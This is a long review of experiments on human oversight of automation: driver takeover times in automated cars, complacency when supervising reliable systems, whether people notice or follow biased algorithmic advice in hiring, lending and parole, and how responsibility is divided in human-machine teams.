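The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who do other things while the car drives have worse situation awareness than they do in manual driving. Drivers are more likely to do other things in highly automated cars, because with adaptive cruise control they still have to attend to the road. Evidence on cars that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that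 some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not, and that findings on workload are also mixed.

Drivers are physically ready to take over from an automated car before they are mentally ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they request a takeover. Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, but that time varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore measure up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

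A driver can make a conscious input without understanding the situation, for example by braking because an alarm sounded and only then discovering why. In one of the experiments in the review, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given seven seconds to take over made their first input after an average of 2.9 seconds but still had low situation awareness.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues (2019) collected takeover times from 520 cases in the literature. According to Liang and colleagues, the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. When nothing was urgent, individual drivers varied even more, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017).

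Some of this variation comes from traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast in that experiment. In another experiment, where drivers had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

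The distribution of takeover times has a long right tail, which means that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take very much longer. A car that allows enough time for the average driver leaves those few without enough. The driver also needs time after the first input to change lanes or slow down. Liang and colleagues call the extra time the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

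Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds. That standard deviation is near the top of the range in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. Suppose also that each driver needs a four-second buffer, the minimum that met the collision target in one of the reviewed experiments.

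| Drivers with enough time | Longest takeover time covered | Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 2.7 seconds (the mean) | 6.7 seconds | 243 metres |
| 95% | 6.1 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 365 metres |
| 99% | 9.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds | 476 metres |

If the time allowed for taking back control is based on the mean, 38% of drivers don't get enough. Giving 99% of drivers enough time requires allowing almost twice as long, and the car travels almost twice as far in that time.

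On these assumptions, the ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows would be enough for about 95% of drivers. This result depends heavily on how absorbed the drivers are. If every driver took twice as long, about a third would not have enough time. The car would then begin its own safe stop, so those drivers would not be left to crash. Slow responses are much more dangerous where the system has no reliable fallback, or where an obstacle appears less than ten seconds away.

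### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers take over faster when they have less time, but they often drive worse afterwards. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the average takeover time fell from 2.89 to 2.10 seconds when the time budget fell from seven seconds to five. Short budgets can make drivers overreact, for example by braking or swerving too hard, which can itself cause a crash. A researcher who measured only takeover time would conclude that the shorter budget was better.

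Stabilisation is harder to score than the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and no accepted standard among them. One common indicator is the smallest time to collision, meaning how close in time the car comes to hitting something at its current speed. A driver who brakes abruptly can score well on this measure but frighten the passengers. Other indicators measure how much the driver moves the steering wheel, how well the car keeps its lane, or how stressful the driver found the takeover.

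From these studies, Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U relation between time budget and outcome. If the budget is much shorter than the driver's takeover time, the outcome is poor. The outcome improves as the budget grows past the takeover time, because the driver can look around and choose a response. After a peak, it gradually declines, because the takeover becomes inefficient and a driver who receives a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

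The rising side of this curve has much better support than the falling side. Liang and colleagues present the relation as qualitative and call for experiments to measure it. Several studies they cite found that safety levelled off rather than declined with very long budgets, so the falling side depends largely on comfort and efficiency. Even the comfort of a long budget seems to vary by driver, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

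The best fixed budget is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 studies, whose recommended budgets range from five to 15 seconds. From those that reported takeover times, they calculate an average buffer of six seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in six of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so some researchers might have recommended a longer one if they had tested it.

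Liang and colleagues suggest an adaptive budget instead. The car would continuously predict how long its driver needs to take over, add a buffer and time the takeover request to match. A driver absorbed in a book in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. The prediction is difficult because the budget itself changes takeover time, as Gold and colleagues' results show. It is also useful only when there is time to spare. If a load falls from a lorry three seconds ahead and the driver needs eight seconds, the prediction cannot give the driver enough time, although the car could use it to start braking without waiting for the driver.

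### Alerts, monitoring, practice and adaptive automation

Better alerts save a little time. Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results appear in Liang and colleagues' review, gave drivers urgent takeover requests through different senses:

| Alert | Mean takeover time during a phone call | Mean takeover time while watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 seconds | 2.42 seconds |
| Sound only | 2.32 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
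| Visual and sound | 2.11 seconds | 1.97 seconds |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 seconds | 1.88 seconds |
| Visual, sound and vibration | 2.22 seconds | 1.95 seconds |

Adding a second signal to a visual one saved about half a second, and adding a third saved nothing more. A car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in half a second, so the saving could prevent a collision, but it is small compared with the differences between drivers. The system also cannot alert anyone to a problem it fails to detect, as with the green "OK" light in the 1992 flight simulation.

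Driver monitoring could identify slow responders before the car asks them to take over. Liang and colleagues rate sensors on the steering wheel and pedals as widely validated for predicting takeover time. They also rate cameras that track the driver's gaze as strong predictors of delay, though the evidence is still emerging and the cameras can fail in poor light or when their view is obstructed. Heart-rate trackers and similar devices are more prone to interference. Much less research examines whether drivers take over more safely in cars that use these sensors.

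Practice alone did little to reduce complacency in the 1992 experiment, where the constant group was still detecting few failures after more than an hour and a half. Exposure to failures was not enough either, since these participants encountered them in every ten-minute block. One possible reason is that a missed malfunction disappeared after ten seconds without any sign that the participant had missed it. People often miss the first failure of an automated aid and do better with later ones, but presumably only if they find out about the first. An organisation that plants anomalies for its operators, as the EDPS recommends, should therefore tell them promptly which ones they missed.

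Adaptive automation, in which tasks pass back and forth between person and machine, gives operators regular practice and something to do. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants track a target, monitor meters and manage fuel by hand for ten minutes. The computer then took over one of the tasks for ten minutes before handing it back, and the cycle ran four times. Participants tracked the target better, and monitored the meters faster and somewhat more accurately, when the computer did one of the other tasks. The benefits shrank with practice. Performance did not drop significantly when participants took a task back, but each task was automated for only six people, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

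Participants supervised the automated task rather poorly in the meantime. The researchers had built in small deviations, such as a slowly drifting target, and asked about them afterwards. Participants reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Ten minutes is too short for skills to fade, so the experiment cannot show how often airline or hospital staff need to do the work by hand.

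### Whether a nearly reliable system is the most dangerous

Some researchers who study algorithmic decision tools conclude from this literature that the most dangerous system to supervise is one that nearly always works. People stay alert with a plainly unreliable system because they expect it to fail. They come to trust a better system and stop checking it, although it still fails often enough to do harm. Their inattention stops mattering much only when the system is almost perfect and better than a competent person.

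They do not expect training to solve the problem. They do not expect extra staff to solve it either, because two people who share a monitoring task may each put in less effort. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend either waiting until the system is better than a person or dividing the task so that the machine handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and the person has real work to do on the rest. They also allow using a plainly imperfect tool, with great caution, to advise a person who still makes the decision.

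A claims system that New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned in 2018 illustrates the division of work. The agency handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Its software, based on 12 million past claims, could approve simple claims and passed the rest to staff. Because it could not decline claims, nobody had to watch it for wrongful refusals. But it could still treat people unequally, because it looked for words that matched known types of accident, and people who described their injuries in an unusual way might have waited longer.

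A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. The harm that gets through depends on how many failures the system produces and what share of them the operator misses. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 decisions:

| System's reliability | Failures | Share the operator catches | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 99.99% | 1 | None | 1 |

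With these figures, the middle system is the most dangerous. But if the operator caught only 80% of the least reliable system's failures, 200 would get through and that system would be the worst. The argument holds only if people supervise the least reliable system very well, and their attention drops so much when reliability improves that more failures get through even though fewer occur.

The 1992 experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Participants with constant automation detected failures about equally badly whether the routine missed two or seven of the 16 malfunctions in ten minutes. If their detection rates were the same, three and a half times as many malfunctions went unnoticed with the less reliable routine. People became complacent even about the routine that missed seven, which was plainly unreliable. Defenders of the argument could reply that even the better routine, which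 caught 87.5% of malfunctions, was far from nearly perfect, so the experiment did not test the range where they expect the most danger.

Outperforming a person is also a doubtful threshold for removing supervision. A machine that makes fewer errors than a person may make different ones, including some that any person would catch. A rare failure can do enormous damage, so a low failure rate alone does not make inattention safe. Reliability can also weaken moral supervision. If a drone never lost its target, its operator would come to trust the tracking and might then stop checking whom it was tracking.

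The argument is most useful as a warning not to assume that a person will catch what a good system misses. The alternating-reliability results suggest that operators need continuing evidence that the system can fail. They do not justify choosing a worse system to keep operators alert, since planted failures can provide the same evidence without harming anyone.

### What simulators cannot show

Simulators let researchers test time budgets that would be too dangerous on a road, and repeat the same emergency for every participant. But participants know they cannot be hurt. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. Manufacturers' records from real vehicles give an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure.

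The largest difference may be how often the systems fail. Even the more reliable routine in the 1992 experiment failed 12 times an hour, whereas a commercial system might work for months between serious failures. A participant who has seen several failures in one morning expects another, while someone who has supervised the same system for three years without incident probably does not. Few experiments stage a single unexpected failure, because doing so yields only one measurement per participant.

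Laboratory failures are also simpler than many real ones. Most driving experiments end with a clear request to take over or a sudden loss of automation. Few use a faulty sensor that gives the system plausible but false data, leaving the driver to decide whether to trust the automation or their own view of the road. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short to measure the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

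## Experiments on noticing unfair decisions

In the experiments on malfunctions, researchers knew exactly when a pointer had drifted and could count who noticed. Researchers studying unfairness get similar certainty by building a bias into a system's advice, then recording what people do with the advice.

People can let biased advice through for three reasons. Suppose a scoring system recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a loan officer approves the refusal. She may not have noticed that the score depended on the postcode. She may have noticed but let it stand because her employer wants fewer defaults. Or she may agree with the refusal because she believes that people from that district don't repay their loans. A clearer display could help in the first case but not in the last.

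*Disparate Interactions* (Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2019), an early experiment on pretrial risk scores, could not separate these causes. Online workers estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some saw a statistical risk score and some did not. Even those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone. In response to it, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. The researchers had not planted a bias in the score, so the experiment showed that people can add unfairness to advice, but not whether they can notice unfairness already in it.

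### When people do not see the bias

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, had 260 people choose candidates for two jobs in an online study. A system gave each applicant a score, which participants could change. One group received scores that treated German and Turkish applicants unequally, and the other received unbiased scores. When the researchers asked the first group directly, about 60% had not noticed the bias.

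This question isolates the first cause, failing to notice unfairness. The answers give only a hit rate, so a researcher would also need the unbiased group's false-alarm rate to calculate sensitivity.

Participants given biased scores changed more of them than participants given unbiased scores. Some may have noticed that two similar applicants had different scores and corrected the scores without recognising the wider pattern. That would help those applicants, but nobody would report the system.

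People with a more negative attitude towards the group were more likely to miss the bias. This suggests that failing to see a bias is hard to separate in practice from sharing it. A low score looks correct to someone who expects Turkish applicants to be weaker, so they notice nothing wrong. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also describe an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to rely on the algorithm's negative advice when it concerned an ethnic minority with a bad reputation, but they did not follow the algorithm in all cases.

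### When people know the system discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to remove the first cause by telling participants about the bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-stage experiment. In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to pay back.

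The researchers then trained systems to predict which applicants would do well. The generic version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the lending task from about 92% to 85%.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The generic system advised 477 of them, the fair system advised 474, and 460 had no advice. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants whether their system took gender and nationality into account, warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and checked that they had understood. The screen also showed the generic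 system's grade beside each applicant's gender and nationality, such as a plus for a man and a minus for a woman.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but neither influenced them much. When a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because both systems had so little influence, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them. Participants' later ratings are better evidence of indifference, since they rated the two systems equally fair.

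Without advice, participants chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The fair system removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias, and German participants were still less likely to choose Italians. The original gender bias was small and only just statistically significant, so its disappearance is weak evidence that fair advice makes people fairer.

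The generic system shifted choices away from Italian applicants. The shift was larger among Italian participants, who had not been biased against other Italians when deciding alone. The system's effect on gender bias is less clear. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues say in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the system replaced the bias against men with one against women. In the full report's main analysis, the bias against men was smaller overall, and male participants were biased against women.

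The researchers had asked participants about their preferences before they chose, which also makes it possible to estimate the third cause, sharing the bias. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this tendency was about as strong with the fair or biased system as with no system. The effects of a person's own preference and the system's advice therefore seem to add together. Fair advice doesn't remove the preference, and biased advice shifts people's choices whether or not they share the bias.

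Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The experiment gave them a similar incentive by paying them for performance and not for fairness. Of the designs here, this one comes closest to isolating the second cause, which is seeing unfairness and not acting. However, participants who passed the check at the start may no longer have been thinking about the bias by the twelfth pair.

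### Following a bias in either direction

If people accept biased advice because they share the bias, they should resist advice that contradicts their stereotypes. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested this with 528 people in the United States. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

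A language model wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could choose four of similar quality for each job. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled race. The jobs were either high-status, such as construction manager, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

Participants received no advice in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI system recommended candidates, and its recommendations showed no racial preference, a moderate one or an absolute one. The researchers based the moderate preference on how real language models ranked the CVs. Some participants saw advice that matched the common association of white people with high-status jobs, and others saw advice that went against it. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates.

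| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Usually white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Usually non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the advice in whichever direction it was biased. The researchers also measured how strongly participants associated race with status, by asking them and by giving them an implicit association test, a sorting task that compares how quickly people link a group with different ideas. Neither measure helped predict participants' choices, so people can evidently pass on a racial bias they don't share.

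The 90% overstates the harm to individual candidates, because participants had to pick three of the four qualified people and so always included at least one from each group. With no advice, each candidate for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the system recommended only white candidates, the chance rose to about 95% for white candidates and fell to about 55% for the others. The others' chance was therefore 58% of that for white candidates, still far below the four-fifths (80%) that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb.

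Participants' failure to notice the bias could explain much of this result. An unbiased system that recommended two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both from the same side a third of the time, so one screen gave participants little reason to suspect discrimination. The candidates were also about equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing worse candidates. Recruiters might well resist more if they could see that the system had passed over a clearly better candidate.

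A low opinion of the system gave participants only limited protection against its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only four points on average when the absolute bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. This may be because they recognised the familiar form of discrimination but missed the unfamiliar one.

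Taking the implicit association test before the screening task seemed to reduce stereotyped choices. Participants who did so favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often than those who took the test afterwards, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The detectable effect was on how participants matched race to job status, regardless of the advice they received. The test may therefore have made people's own choices less stereotyped without making them better at resisting a biased system.

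The professionals in the European experiment followed advice far less than these participants did. The warning about discrimination cannot fully explain this, because professionals using the fair system followed its advice just as rarely. The professionals had also just stated their preferences, and their applicants differed in income, education and interview score, so they had other grounds for choosing. How far people follow a biased system seems to depend heavily on how much else they can base their decisions on. Data from recruitment platforms, covered in a later section, suggest the opposite of Wilson and colleagues' result.

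### Whether explanations help

An ordinary explanation shows which factors led a system to its output. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites two discouraging findings about how such explanations affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make joint human-AI decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted advice more readily when it was explained but were no more accurate.

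Hiring studies are no more encouraging. One study's title gives its result: *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. In another, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, people who received recommendations tended to select fewer candidates of a foreign race than people who received none. Participants were less likely to select a foreign-race candidate when the system recommended that candidate, perhaps because they distrusted the algorithm. The European experiment also included ordinary explanations, and participants did not rate the system as less fair when an explanation showed a minus sign beside the word "female".

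Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, which describes the system's bias directly. They asked 48 people in the US to decide whether to grant parole. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. None took part as an expert. The researchers took real criminal records from Florida and gave each race and sex group a copy of every record, so all the groups had the same reoffending rate.

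Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The chart showed how biased the system was, against which ethnic group, and how much each factor contributed. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. They balanced the recommendations across race, sex and actual reoffending, so the recommendations contained no planted bias and no useful information. The study therefore tests whether the charts reduce people's own biases, the third cause, and not whether people notice bias in a system.

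Daish and colleagues measured how far each participant's accuracy on Black candidates differed, in either direction, from their accuracy on white candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between men and women fell similarly, as did several other measures of unfairness. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

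These falls may have nothing to do with fairness. When the gap between groups is measured without regard to its direction, chance alone produces a gap on average, and the average gap is larger when there are fewer decisions. For example, someone might have a 60% chance of judging each case correctly, whatever the candidate's race or sex. With eight decisions, four for each group, the expected gap is 26.7 points.

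| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With advice | 16 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

An unbiased group of participants would have produced nearly the same pattern. Daish and colleagues report that, in a simulation they ran beforehand, the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. That result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. Comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition would resolve the discrepancy.

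Another reason for doubt is that the charts contained random numbers, so participants could not have used them to pick out bad advice. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. However, Daish and colleagues found that decisions to deny parole were correct more often with the chart (63%) than with advice alone (53%), though they say it is unclear why the charts would have changed people's behaviour. Telling people about a system's bias is still a reasonable idea, but this study does not establish that it makes decisions fairer.

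### People asked to oversee often redo the work

In all these experiments, people saw a few cases and made a decision on each. Real overseers often have many finished decisions and must choose which to examine. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed this in four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. A language model had graded 82 student answers, 41 for each of two exercises. Participants had a sample solution, the graded answers, and 20 minutes to check the marks.

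Workshop participants often tried to check every test, although 20 minutes allowed less than 15 seconds for each answer, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as learning where the system was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which seems unlikely to turn up the worst errors. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better interfaces, so they show how people approach oversight but not how many errors each approach would catch.

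Redoing the task is a sensible way to find wrong marks, because the overseer can compare each one with the sample solution, but it works poorly for finding unfairness. Suppose the system took half a mark off answers in imperfect English. An overseer who regraded each answer might see every deduction as a matter of judgement and never sort the answers by who wrote them. If they also disliked clumsy English, they would make the same deductions and confirm the system's marks. Regrading is also slow, and an overseer who spends the whole session on it has done only task supervision.

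### What operators learn from their mistakes

In task supervision, operators usually find out when they have missed something. A driver who doesn't notice the car drifting will feel it cross the line. There are exceptions, such as the flight simulation in which missed malfunctions disappeared after ten seconds. People supervising fairness usually don't find out when they have missed an unfair decision. A recruiter who follows biased advice meets the people the company hired but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

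The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed raised this problem themselves. They said they could not judge how their decisions had turned out without feedback on their own performance or the system's. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the system.

Feedback on performance alone could make people worse at supervising fairness. Bankers in the European experiment earned about 109 points on average without advice. They would have earned 120 by always following the discriminatory system and 115 by always following the fair one, so a banker who saw only repayments would have learned to trust the discriminatory system. In hiring, applicants recommended by the discriminatory system completed 65 sums on average, compared with 61 for those recommended by the fair one. These figures may overstate both systems' performance, because the researchers did not test the systems on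 a separate set of applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own biases as well as their performance. This is difficult when an individual's bias is small. In their experiment, participants without advice chose the woman in about 54% of otherwise equal pairs. An analyst would need about 1,100 such pairs to establish a bias of that size in a single recruiter, with the same risks of error as in the earlier lending example. An employer could collect that many by pooling a whole department's decisions, but the result would not show whether any one recruiter shared the bias.

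## Experiments on moral decisions in mixed teams, and on who is blamed

A few researchers have given a person and a machine a stream of morally difficult decisions and divided the work between them in different ways, much as in the team design patterns described earlier. These experiments are small and use simulations with simple rule-based machines, but they test moral takeover more directly than studies of biased advice do.

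### Who gets the hospital beds

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a triage experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds for Covid patients. Twenty-one people with no medical background played the doctor on duty. In each round they had three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment for 16 patients, who arrived gradually and could get worse while they waited. Participants followed a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines and used their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer.

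Participants first worked alone and then tried three team designs in random order. In the advice design, the machine showed statistics and recommended a treatment, but the participant decided. In the sharing design, the participant and the machine divided the patients, and the machine passed back those whose priority scores were too close to separate. In the autonomous design, the machine decided for every patient, using values the participant had stated beforehand, and the participant could only watch.

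The researchers measured three kinds of human control. Subjective control was how much participants felt in control and how content they were with the decisions afterwards. Normative control was the share of decisions that followed the guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience. Moral control was whether decisions matched the participant's own views on how age, gender, marital status and profession should count.

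Overall, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. The rate was highest with sharing, then with advice, and was not significantly higher with the autonomous machine than when participants worked alone. More of the simulated patients also survived with sharing or advice. Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between designs. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason not to measure control only by asking operators. Participants reported less moral strain when the machine decided everything, but they liked that design least.

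Person and machine together followed the guidelines more often than either did separately, which suggests synergy. However, everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain part of the improvement over working alone. The comparison with the autonomous machine avoids this problem, but the machine followed a crude rule. It gave patients one, two or three points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms, then adjusted the total by up to one point for fitness and social characteristics. Intensive care required three points and a ward bed required two.

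Suppose a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian aged 28, with moderate symptoms and low fitness, would start with two points, lose 0.8 and be sent home. Losing just 0.1 would also have sent him home, whereas a patient had to gain a full point to move up a level. When the adjustment changed a patient's care, it therefore almost always reduced it, even when a better bed was free. A more balanced rule might have made the autonomous design look better.

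The measure of moral control failed. Scores were close to zero in every design, including the autonomous one, where the researchers had built in the participants' own values. They suspect that their questionnaire was too abstract to reveal what people really valued. The scoring method may also explain the low scores. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one home counted as a violation of that value, apparently even if the patient had only mild symptoms.

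The guideline measure also has a weakness, because the nurse judged each patient separately without considering how many beds were left. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that some participants kept an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient who might arrive later. Keeping a bed free could save lives, but it would count as a mistake under this measure.

The team had tried similar designs on seven health professionals, who thought aloud as they worked (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). Many of the professionals changed their minds when the machine's advice differed from their own opinion. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts.

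Most of the professionals found it hard to keep an overview when they shared patients with the machine. They could no longer use any bed it filled, so they felt they had to monitor its patients as well as their own. Sharing improved decisions in the later experiment, so a design can evidently do this and still put the operator under strain. When the machine decided alone, all seven were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for its decisions.

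### Robots that pass on the hard decisions

In the triage experiments, the machine had no general measure of how morally sensitive a decision was. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) built such a measure for two simulated firefighting robots. Seventy-two people, recruited from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, worked with both robots to rescue victims from a burning office building.

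The researchers consulted firefighters and asked 54 people to rate the moral sensitivity of various situations from 0 to 6. They used the ratings to fit a formula for each type of decision. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. For a victim far from the source in a very hot building with 40 minutes left, M is 4.47. The less autonomous robot handed over any decision with M above 3.5, so it would leave this one to the participant. The more autonomous robot used a threshold of 5.0, so it would make this decision itself. In the experiment, the less autonomous robot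 handed over 71% of decisions and the more autonomous robot 19%. Participants could take any decision back from a robot or return one to it.

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, rating it 5.81 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Their trust in the robots' ability did not differ significantly. They also disagreed more with the more autonomous robot about who should decide, both in their questionnaire answers and by overriding its choices.

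Some participants saw only the basic message, some also saw how much each factor contributed to the predicted sensitivity, and others saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences took back more decisions, especially the more sensitive ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on the overall measure of control.

The most direct evidence on moral takeover is how rarely participants stepped in. The researchers estimated from separate comfort ratings that people become uncomfortable with a machine deciding once M reaches about 4.2. The more autonomous robot kept decisions up to 5.0, and participants took back on average only 27% of those between 4.2 and 5.0, even though every message included the predicted sensitivity. But the 4.2 threshold came from other people's ratings, so a participant who left a decision with the robot may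 have been comfortable with that.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the robots differed. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one.

Control was also slightly higher with the less autonomous robot, at 51% compared with 47%. The control score was the lowest of five component scores: experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions and sense of responsibility. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The less autonomous robot already handed everything above 4.2 to the person, so someone who never intervened got full marks for interventions, but lost marks for doing the same with the other robot.

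The researchers did not measure workload separately. The questions on experienced control covered time pressure and keeping an overview. Experienced control determined the final score in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues infer that making more decisions was more demanding. This is plausible, but the questions also covered discomfort and responsibility, so they do not isolate workload.

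### The moral crumple zone

If a robot makes a fatal decision that the operator could have taken back, people may blame the operator for not doing so. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility is misplaced onto a person who had only limited control over the automated system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system at their own expense.

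Elish developed the idea from accidents and their media coverage, but it also applies to routine work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. When the nurse assigned to check the chatbot misses the error, people blame the nurse.

Sterz and colleagues set out conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge and the power to intervene, that help identify misplaced blame. An operator who met these conditions and ignored an obvious fault is not in a moral crumple zone.

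### How responsible operators feel

Designers sometimes limit an operator's choices to prevent dangerous mistakes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such limits affect safety and the operator's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from an automated delivery drone. In each video, a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

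A simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions for some participants, leaving them four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

Participants with a single available action decided faster and more accurately. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, since that action was the correct one. But participants with two or four actions did not do significantly better than those with six. The system removed the least suitable actions, which people could perhaps have ruled out themselves, and left the more tempting wrong ones.

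Participants with one action also felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups, and felt they had less knowledge of it and had done less to cause it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. The number of actions also did not significantly change how responsible participants thought the developer was. The abstract reports the same for the AI system, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

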